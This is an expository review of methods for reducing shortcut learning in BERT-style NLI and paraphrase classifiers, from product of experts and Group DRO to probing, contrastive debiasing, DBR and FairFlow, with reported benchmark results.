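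Reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization can then use the shallow model's predictions. Because the shallow model picks up several biases at once, it reduces the influence of more examples than a model of a single bias would. To limit this, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten its predictions during training, a step they call annealing. They raise the predictions to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, so that by the end a prediction of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes about 0.73, 0.14 and 0.14. If the power falls to 0, the last steps are the same as ordinary training, and in a test on PAWS the model's old behaviour came back.

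*Learning from others' mistakes* creates a weak learner by using a smaller model instead of a smaller sample. The model is a version of TinyBERT with 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. It trains on all of MNLI, reaches 67% accuracy, and then replaces the bias-only model in product of experts. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 recovers part of the lost in-domain accuracy.

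Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, need no second network. They place a small classifier on the third of BERT's twelve layers, because the lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. The classifier and the full model train together and weight each other's examples:

- If the classifier gives the correct label more than 80%, the full model's loss is multiplied by one minus that probability.
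- If the full model gives the correct label less than 50%, the classifier's loss is multiplied by that probability, which keeps the classifier on easy examples early in training.

The classifier also calculates how much each word contributes to its decision. During training, Ghaddar and colleagues add random noise to the representations of the words that contribute most, so the later layers can't depend on them.

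| Source of the bias predictions | Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | Product of experts | 80.7% | 68.5% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | Product of experts, annealed | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | Confidence regularization | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 pairs | Confidence regularization, annealed | 84.3% | 67.1% |
| TinyBERT | Product of experts | 81.4% | 68.8% |
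| TinyBERT | Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| BERT's third layer | Reweighting and noise | 83.2% | 71.2% |

Ordinary BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and about 62% on HANS in these experiments. The gains on HANS are close to those from hand-designed overlap features, although none of the weak models was built to detect overlap. In-domain accuracy usually falls further than with those features. With product of experts, for example, MNLI accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the shallow model and 1.6 with the overlap features. Confidence regularization again reduced in-domain accuracy the least. Ghaddar and colleagues' 71.2% is the best HANS score in the table, but they tuned their settings on the out-of-domain test sets. However, they used one configuration for all three tasks, which limits how closely it could fit any single test.

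The average HANS scores combine a gain on one label with a loss on the other. With TinyBERT as the weak learner, *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the non-entailed pairs and fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed ones. Some of the improvement therefore comes from answering "entailment" less often.

On QQP, the shallow model had a much larger effect than named features. Combined with reweighting, it raised BERT's F1 on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, while overlap features raised it to 51.2. But it also lowered F1 on QQP's own paraphrases from 87.9 to 75.7, while overlap features lowered it to 85.5.

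The best argument for leaving the bias unnamed comes from results on other datasets. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four inference datasets made in different ways. Debiasing against overlap alone raised scores on two datasets and lowered them on the other two, for an average gain of 0.4 points, while debiasing with the shallow model raised scores on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The differences are small, but they suggest that targeting one bias can make a model worse at something else.

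### Training for the worst group

A separate line of research starts from groups of examples instead of a bias-only model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides MNLI (also called MultiNLI) into six groups, one for each combination of a label and the presence or absence of a negation word in the hypothesis. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs are entailed pairs with a negation word. A model can do badly on a group that small with little effect on its average accuracy.

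Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. In practice, training keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, multiplies it by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss, and rescales the weights so they add to 1. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 2.0. With $\eta = 0.5$, a large value chosen for illustration, one update moves the weights to 0.29 and 0.71.

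Group DRO barely improves on ordinary training if training continues until the model fits nearly all the training data. BERT then got at least 99% of the training pairs right in every group, so there was no badly fitted group left to improve. On the worst group of test pairs, Group DRO's accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, Group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group and ordinary training reached 66.0%. Giving rare groups more weight, in inverse proportion to their size, did not work on MNLI. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ordinary training.

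The need to stop early contrasts with Tu and colleagues' finding that longer ordinary training improves scores on HANS. The two results don't directly conflict, because they concern different cues and test pairs, but they support opposite choices about when to stop training.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) try to remove this requirement. They train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on a dataset in which those examples appear several times. As before, the idea is that a model follows the shortcut early in training, so its errors should include the examples where the shortcut fails.

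| Method | Group labels for the training data | Average accuracy, MNLI | Worst-group accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy less than half as much as Group DRO did, and lowered average accuracy almost four times as much. It did better on three other datasets, two of them image datasets, and across all four it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

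Liu and colleagues' analysis of the errors helps to explain the weak result on MNLI. The worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word, on which the ordinary model scored 67.9%, compared with 94.5% on contradictions with a negation word. The first model got 67% of this group's training examples wrong, but the group makes up only 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the first model's errors. These figures imply that the first model got roughly 30% of the whole training set wrong, so nearly all the repeated examples came from other groups.

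The method still needs some group labels, so someone has to know which groups to check. Liu and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on a dataset of bird photos where the background is a misleading cue.

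### What a weak model learns first

All the label-free methods assume that whatever a weak model learns first is the bias, and good evidence supports this for the best-known cues. *Learning from others' mistakes* examines the 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with the most confidence. TinyBERT answered "contradiction" in 46% of them, and nearly all of those hypotheses contained a negation word. It answered "entailment" in another 51%, and most of those pairs shared at least five words. On HANS, it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the others, which is almost exactly what the overlap rule would produce.

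But a weak model can learn more than the bias. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models and tested them on the MNLI pairs that a classifier using only overlap features gets wrong. Nine scored between 56% and 59%, and the tenth failed to train. A model that followed only the overlap rule would get nearly all of these pairs wrong, and guessing would get a third of them right. The shallow models also got 48% to 50% right on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. They had probably begun to learn the task, though they may have solved some pairs in each set with a different cue.

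Ghaddar and colleagues found cases such as the MNLI pair "What changed?" and "What was unique?", whose correct label is neutral. The pair has no negation and little overlap, yet a classifier on BERT's third layer gave the right answer with 92% confidence when it trained on all examples equally. Training against such a classifier would reduce what the main model learns from a good example. Letting the full model steer the classifier towards easy examples lowered the classifier's confidence in that answer to 10%. Removing this step lowered BERT's accuracy from 83.2% to 81.5% on MNLI and from 71.2% to 64.6% on HANS.

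The most direct test was in *Learning from others' mistakes*, which varied the size of the weak learner from 4 million to 41 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. With the largest weak learner, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI, which is below chance. It had learned to avoid the weak learner's answers, even though they were usually right. This would have looked like the best result to a researcher who checked only the non-entailed pairs.

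Mislabelled examples cause a further problem. A weak model that has learned some of the task will confidently predict a different label for them, and the debiasing method will then treat them as especially informative. *Learning from others' mistakes* uses a procedure from earlier work to map MNLI's training pairs by how the weak learner's predictions changed during training. The confident errors fall in a region where many examples are mislabelled, according to that earlier work.

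A weak model's errors point to shortcuts only if the model is weak enough, and how weak depends on the dataset. Utama and colleagues' rule of aiming for 60% to 70% accuracy is a reasonable starting point for MNLI, but it has no theory behind it. On a dataset with weaker cues, a model would have to learn more of the task to reach that accuracy.

### Proposing shortcuts and testing them

Debiasing with a weak model also doesn't show which cues the method removed. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, has a language model describe possible shortcuts in words and code, then tests whether a classifier uses them.

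On MNLI, a language model reads a sample of 5,000 training pairs in batches, without the labels, and suggests surface patterns that the task doesn't require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. This produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept patterns whose association with a label was significant in two separate parts of the data, and selected the ten best. These included three versions of word overlap (linked to entailment), negation words (contradiction) and long hypotheses (neutral).

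Up to this point the results describe only the data. The next steps test a trained model:

1. A screening test looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually signals. If the model still predicts the usual label more often than it does without the pattern, the pattern moves on.
2. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The line of code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds. Failed edits go back with feedback.
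3. The model labels both versions. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

Removing the strongest form of overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8. Three of the patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a difference that analyzing the dataset could not have revealed.

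The tenth pattern, which failed the test for both models, combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with its label of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation need not lead to a shortcut. But the average shift was about 7 points, well over the threshold. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

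In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When a pair contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of one pattern can include the effects of others.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews, where words such as "stupid" and "superb" are legitimate evidence. None of the 13 patterns they could test on two datasets passed, and the average shift was below one point. They wanted this result, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores those words, because an edit that removes "stupid" and keeps the review negative will probably replace it with another negative word.

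To debias models, Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns as inputs to a bias-only model for product of experts and added weights that balance the groups. This raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its in-domain score by at most 1.2 points. The HANS score varied by 4.4 points between runs and is no better than those of the 2020 and 2021 methods, which started from a baseline about ten points higher. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from a baseline of 74.5%.

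UNMASK did better on a dataset of online comments, where mentions of certain groups of people are spuriously correlated with toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups of comments and retrained only the last layer of BERT on them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work using the same retraining method with hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. The patterns covered six of the eight identities in the hand-made labels, missing "male" and "female". On MNLI, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points without improving robustness. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that retraining the last layer alone can't correct for syntactic patterns spread across three labels.

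The discovery stage can also examine data used to train and test reward models, which score an assistant's answers during post-training. In one benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, it found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals were associated with whether an answer was preferred. The experiment did not test any reward models, so it shows only that one could exploit these patterns. UNMASK finds only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or writing style.

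## 2021 to 2025: Removing the bias from a model's representations

Until 2021, researchers judged debiasing methods mainly by a model's predictions on test sets such as HANS, and assumed that a model whose predictions improved had also learned better features. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov tested this assumption by examining the models' representations. They found that whether two sentences shared their words was easier to predict from a debiased model's representations than from an ordinary model's. Several groups then tried to remove biased features from the representations themselves.

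### Probing for a bias

A fine-tuned BERT turns a pair of sentences into a list of 768 numbers, called the pair's representation, and a final layer converts these into logits. To probe the model, researchers freeze it, compute the representations of many pairs, and train a small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of each pair from its representation alone. If the probe succeeds on new pairs, the representation contains information about that property.

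Mendelson and Belinkov probed for three properties: whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether it contains one of 27 negation words. Half the pairs in each probing set had the property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation.

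Accuracy is a poor measure of how clearly a representation encodes a property, because a probe with enough training data can learn the answers even when the encoding is unclear. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) report that a probe on the lowest layer of an older language model predicted words' parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy. When they replaced the real tags with one random tag per word, which the probe could only memorise, its accuracy was 96.3%.

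They propose measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full cost, which is $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block and use the predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

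$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where $t_1$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gives 0.5 costs a full bit. Compression is the cost without any probe, $n \log_2 K$ for $n$ labels, divided by $L$. It is high when a probe can learn the property from few examples. For the parts of speech it was 29.5 with the real tags and 16.9 with the random ones, so it separates the two cases that accuracy confused.

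The table below shows Mendelson and Belinkov's results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column gives each model's own accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | n/a |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | n/a |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
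| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularization, shallow model | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

With two classes, a compression of 3.2 means that each label takes 0.31 bits on average to encode, and 4.9 means 0.20. Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap much easier to read from the representations than it was after pretraining, and every debiasing method in the table makes it easier still. Stronger debiasing has a larger effect, with compression rising when Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4. Other linguistic information changed little; average compression for verb tense, for example, was 2.38 in the ordinary model and 2.52 in the debiased ones.

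The link between readability and robustness is less certain. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated the two across models for seven combinations of dataset and bias. Six of the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, but each was based on only six to eight models, too few for any to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two results for confidence regularization also did not fit the positive trend. On SNLI, the method raised accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%, while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. On MNLI, it gave the highest compression for negation words, 2.85 compared with 2.42 for ordinary BERT, but did not improve accuracy on the hard pairs.

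### Why a readable feature need not be used

A probe can show that a representation contains some information, but the model's final layer may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks only on MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose a label. A probe could still predict the tense of other sentences from the networks' representations with about 80% accuracy, almost as well as for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with.

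In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether a model uses a property. They train a linear probe to predict the property, delete the directions it uses from the representation, and repeat until no new linear probe beats the majority baseline. They then check whether the model's own predictions have changed. In BERT, a probe's accuracy didn't indicate which properties mattered to the model's predictions. A probe could identify the first word of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Deleting parts of speech, which were also easy for a probe to identify, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

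A model may also need the biased feature. To tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", it has to encode both that the words are the same and that their roles have changed. Joshi and colleagues class overlap and negation as necessary but not sufficient for the label, and they found that removing necessary features from a model's representations significantly hurt its performance. Overlap could therefore become easier to extract from a model's representations because the model is comparing the sentences more carefully. Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge that having more extractable overlap is not necessarily a bad trait.

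Two later papers suggest how a model's predictions can improve while its representations keep the bias. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that models trained in the ordinary way often learn both the proper and the spurious features, but that the final layer can give the spurious ones too much weight. Retraining only that layer on a small balanced dataset matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributes most of Group DRO's improvement to better weighting of features in the final layer. This explanation may not fully apply to natural language inference, since Ravuru and Srivastava's last-layer retraining did not make BERT more robust on MNLI.

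The probing results therefore refute the claim that these methods work by removing the bias from the representation, but they don't show that the debiased models still rely on that bias.

### How contrastive learning works

A contrastive loss acts directly on representations. For each training example, called the anchor, researchers choose some examples that should have similar representations (positives) and others that should have different ones (negatives). Training moves the anchor's representation towards the positives and away from the negatives.

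Let $z$ be the anchor's representation, $z^+$ that of one positive, and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those of the negatives. A common form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

The dot product $z \cdot z^+$ multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The fraction is a softmax, so the loss is the cross-entropy of picking the positive from a set that also contains the negatives.

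The temperature, $\tau$, determines how much the closest negatives dominate. Suppose the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive, 0.8 to one negative and 0.2 to another. With a temperature of 1, the softmax gives them 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so the loss pushes the closer negative away less than twice as hard as the other. With a temperature of 0.04, the softmax gives about 0.92, 0.08 and almost zero, so the loss pushes away almost only the closer negative.

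Contrastive learning on labelled data usually treats examples with the same label as positives and all others as negatives. This can preserve a shortcut, because two entailed MNLI pairs often both have high word overlap, and a model can bring their representations together by encoding that overlap. What the loss removes therefore depends on the choice of examples. FairFlow later used a contrastive loss with deliberately damaged inputs.

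### Debiasing contrastive learning

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, choose positives that share the anchor's label but not its bias, and negatives that share its bias but not its label. They call the method debiasing contrastive learning (DCT). It works as follows:

1. They train TinyBERT on the whole dataset as the bias-only model and save a copy after each pass.
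2. They collect the training examples for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. In these examples a cue probably points the wrong way.
3. For each anchor, they take as positives the 150 examples in this collection that have the same label and are least similar to the anchor.
4. They add a negative that has a different label and is closest to the anchor in the bias-only model's representation. They choose it again for each pass, using the copy of the bias-only model from that pass, because the cues that a model encodes change during training.

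If the anchor is an entailed pair with many shared words, a suitable positive might be an entailed pair with few shared words, which TinyBERT labelled neutral. A suitable negative would be a pair with many shared words that is not entailed. A representation dominated by shared words would put the anchor close to the negative and far from the positive, which gives a large loss.

A contrastive loss works better with many examples to compare, but encoding thousands of them at every step would be slow. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep a queue of representations from earlier steps, adding the newest and dropping the oldest. A second copy of the encoder, the momentum encoder, produces these representations, because the main encoder's weights change so quickly that its older representations would soon be out of date. At each step, the momentum encoder's weights move only about 0.1% of the way towards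 the main encoder's, so the stored representations remain comparable. Examples in the queue with a different label from the anchor serve as additional negatives.

The full loss combines this with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L = (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{DCT}}$$

Here $L_{\text{DCT}}$ is the contrastive loss averaged over the positives, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Every example contributes to the cross-entropy term with its correct label and full weight, whereas product of experts shrinks the gradient on examples that the bias-only model can solve.

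Lyu and colleagues repeated the probing test on MNLI, using TinyBERT as the bias-only model for every debiasing method:

| Method | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy | Negation, compression | Negation, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 3.29 | 88.8% | 2.44 | 85.4% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 2.53 | 87.1% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 2.47 | 86.7% |
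| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 93.3% | 2.70 | 89.2% |
| DCT | 2.79 | 85.4% | 1.88 | 80.3% |

The earlier methods again made both features easier to extract, while DCT made them harder to extract. The reduction was larger on SNLI, where compression for negation words fell from 4.08 to 2.25. But DCT reversed only part of the bias that fine-tuning had added to the representation. On MNLI, a probe could still detect overlap 85% of the time, compared with 77% for Mendelson and Belinkov's BERT before fine-tuning.

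Its accuracy was good both in-domain and on the harder tests:

| Method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.2% | 61.2% | 90.6% | 72.7% | 87.1% | 56.5% |
| Reweighting | 82.6% | 66.2% | 86.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 61.6% |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 67.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.2% | 64.9% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 59.7% |
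| DCT | 84.2% | 68.3% | 90.6% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 63.3% |

The Scramble Test reorders words so that word overlap is misleading for a model trained on SNLI. Scores on the test vary by four to seven points between runs. On HANS, DCT beat product of experts by only one point, about as much as HANS scores vary between runs, but DCT kept BERT's in-domain accuracy on all three datasets.

The choice of examples accounts for most of the gain on HANS. With randomly chosen positives and negatives, the contrastive loss gave 63.2% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. Restoring only one of the two selection rules gave about 66% on HANS. To obtain enough positives, Lyu and colleagues also added the collected counterexamples to the training data. These examples were already in that data, so the model presumably saw them more often, much as in Just Train Twice, and this simpler change may account for part of the benefit.

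The HANS result also depends on the settings. Scores ranged from 64.9% to 68.3% with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 for collecting the counterexamples. The final version uses the threshold, number of positives and number of selected negatives that did best on HANS, so 68.3% is probably somewhat optimistic.

### Robustness without a less readable bias

Lyu and colleagues argue that methods which leave the bias in the representation improve out-of-domain performance but lower in-domain accuracy. Confidence regularization is a counterexample in their own results. It made word overlap easier to extract from the representation than any other method did, yet its MNLI accuracy was almost the same as ordinary BERT's.

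A newer comparison suggests the connection is even weaker. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT with ten debiasing methods and probed each model. The table shows four of the ten. CNC is another contrastive method, and InterpoLL is the paper's own method.

| Method | Overlap, compression | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 2.9 | 62.4% | 84.9% |
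| Group DRO | 3.1 | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.5 | 71.9% | 84.7% |
| CNC | 2.8 | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 75.6% | 84.6% |

Group DRO, confidence regularization and CNC have almost the same HANS score, although their compression ranges from 2.8 to 4.5. InterpoLL is 13 points more accurate than ordinary BERT on HANS, but its compression is only 0.2 lower, which is less than the variation between runs. So how easily overlap can be read from a model's representations seems to be a poor predictor of how robust the model is to it.

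InterpoLL also changes representations, but in a simpler way than DCT. A TinyBERT model first divides the training data into examples it gets right, which probably contain a helpful cue, and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on an example $i$ from the first group, Korakakis and colleagues mix its representation with that of a random example $j$ from the second group that has the same label:

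$$z = (1 - \lambda) z_i + \lambda z_j$$

They draw $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the original example always makes up at least half of the mixture. The cue becomes weaker, but the label is still correct. When they instead added the easy examples to the difficult ones, accuracy rose on the easy examples and fell on the difficult ones.

Training on MNLI took four hours with ordinary fine-tuning, five with InterpoLL and 39 with CNC, the contrastive method. Korakakis and colleagues did not test whether mixing also suppresses useful information, such as negation, which the task requires.

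### Kernel whitening

*Kernel-Whitening* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a shortcut works because a biased feature and the proper features occur together in the training data. If a transformation of the representations made these features independent, and the proper features determined the label, the biased feature would no longer predict the label. The method does not use a bias-only model.

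Ordinary whitening rescales and rotates the representations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes only linear relationships. Kernel whitening first describes each example by its similarity to a set of other examples, using a function that can also capture nonlinear relationships. It then weights the training examples to make the covariance between the new features as small as possible, and trains the classifier with those weights.

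With 64 components, kernel whitening raised BERT's score on HANS from 61.1% to 70.1% and barely changed its score on MNLI, from 84.3% to 84.4%. Ordinary whitening scored 69.9% on HANS and 84.3% on MNLI, so the kernel step added little on this task. On PAWS, kernel whitening raised accuracy on non-paraphrases from 9.8% to 32.4% but lowered it on paraphrases from 96.9% to 91.2%. One pass over MNLI took 38% longer than with ordinary fine-tuning.

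Gao and colleagues confirmed that the covariance between features fell during training, but they did not probe for overlap or negation. A property such as "shares many words" may be spread over many components, so making the components independent doesn't guarantee that overlap is independent of meaning. Whitening by itself doesn't hide a bias either, since a linear probe can undo a rotation and rescaling.

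### Divergence-based regularization

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, look for the shortcut in individual words. Their method, divergence-based regularization, hides the words that most influence a prediction and penalises the model if its prediction changes.

To find these words, they fine-tune an ordinary BERT model and apply integrated gradients, a technique that divides responsibility for a prediction among the parts of the input. The gradient at the actual input would show how a small change to each word vector affects the prediction, but it can be close to zero when the model is already confident. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient over a series of inputs that runs from a blank one to the real one:

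$$g = (x - x_0) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f_y\!\left(x_0 + \frac{k}{m}(x - x_0)\right)$$

Here $x$ contains the word vectors, $x_0$ is a baseline of zeros, $m$ is the number of steps, and $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The size of $g$ for each token (a word or part of a word) measures that token's influence. Li and colleagues select the three most influential tokens in each example.

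An influential token may be a shortcut or proper evidence. To decide how often to mask the tokens, Li and colleagues train a small bias-only model on the representations of these three tokens alone. An example's shortcut degree is the variance of the model's predicted probabilities, rescaled within each batch to run from 0 to 1. Three equal probabilities have a variance of 0, and complete certainty gives 0.333. An example with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.163. In a batch containing both extremes, its shortcut degree would be 0.49, so the method would mask its influential tokens in about half of the passes over the data, choosing at random each time.

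The main model then processes both the intact input and the masked one. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of predicted probabilities and $a$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{a_k} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{a_k}$$

The divergence between the model's predictions on the intact and masked inputs is zero when they are identical and at most 0.69. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the intact input plus $\lambda$ times this divergence, with $\lambda$ set to 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to the correct label and 0.05 to each of the other two on the intact input, but 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on the masked one. The cross-entropy is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.15, so on MNLI the penalty adds 0.22 to the loss, about twice the cross-entropy.

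Training thus rewards the model for making the same prediction when the input's most influential words are masked. This is reasonable if those words are a shortcut and the rest of the input still determines the label. If the words are necessary, the masked input no longer determines the label, and the model can keep its prediction only by guessing from what remains, perhaps using another shortcut. It can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident on both the original and masked inputs. The debiased models were less confident overall, though that would also happen if they relied less on shortcuts.

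Li and colleagues recognise the danger of masking words that matter, such as "excellent" in "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", so they mask at random instead of every time. Masking every time scored lower than random masking on both in-domain and out-of-domain tests. Compared with ordinary BERT, masking every time did no better on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and 1.8 points better on the second.

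The random masking depends on the bias-only model to separate shortcuts from evidence, but the model's confidence alone can't separate them, because it could be just as high for evidence such as "excellent" as for a misleading cue. In MNLI's contradictions, the method selects words including "not", "no" and "never", which are often shortcuts but may also be essential to the meaning.

The bias-only model's accuracy is another reason for doubt. It labelled 97% of a sample of MNLI pairs correctly, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it measures shortcuts well. But ordinary BERT gets only about 84% right with both sentences, and classifiers given the whole hypothesis but not the premise get about 55%. The model's three input words are unlikely to contain that much information alone. More plausibly, its accuracy is high because the words' representations came from a BERT model already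 trained on the same pairs with the correct labels, and because Li and colleagues used those labels to choose the words. If so, a high shortcut degree may often mean only that BERT had already learned the pair's label.

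## 2024: Training a model to be undecided on biased views

Divergence-based regularization hides the most influential words of an input and trains the model to keep its prediction. FairFlow, which Cheng and Amiri presented in November 2024, instead damages an example so badly that nobody could do the task properly, then trains the model to give every label the same probability for the damaged version. This version is a biased view because a shortcut may still work on it.

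Cheng and Amiri illustrate the idea with the premise "Fun for children." and the hypothesis "Fun for adults but not children." A model should answer "contradiction" when given both sentences, but should assign each of the three labels a probability of one third when given only the hypothesis. If it confidently answers "contradiction" from the hypothesis alone, it is probably relying on a cue such as "not".

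### Earlier work on nonsensical inputs

The idea of penalising confidence on such inputs came from research on explaining predictions. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) kept deleting the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one SNLI example, the premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model answered "contradiction" with 97.7% confidence, and gave the same answer with 70.6% confidence when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing". The shortest SNLI hypotheses that preserved the answer averaged 1.5 words.

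To correct this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to maximise

$$\sum_{(x, y)} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the shortened inputs and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at 85.7%, and the average length of the shortest hypotheses rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Training on randomly shortened inputs brought no such improvement. The aim was to make models easier to interpret, and the experiments did not include hard or out-of-domain test sets.

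*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar penalty to reduce reliance on keywords. It keeps the words that a classifier attends to most, masks some of the others at random, and penalises the model when its prediction differs from a uniform one. It also trains the model to fill in masked keywords from the context. For a sentiment classifier trained on food reviews, these two steps together reduced the accuracy gap between food and film reviews from 19.2 to 10.9 points.

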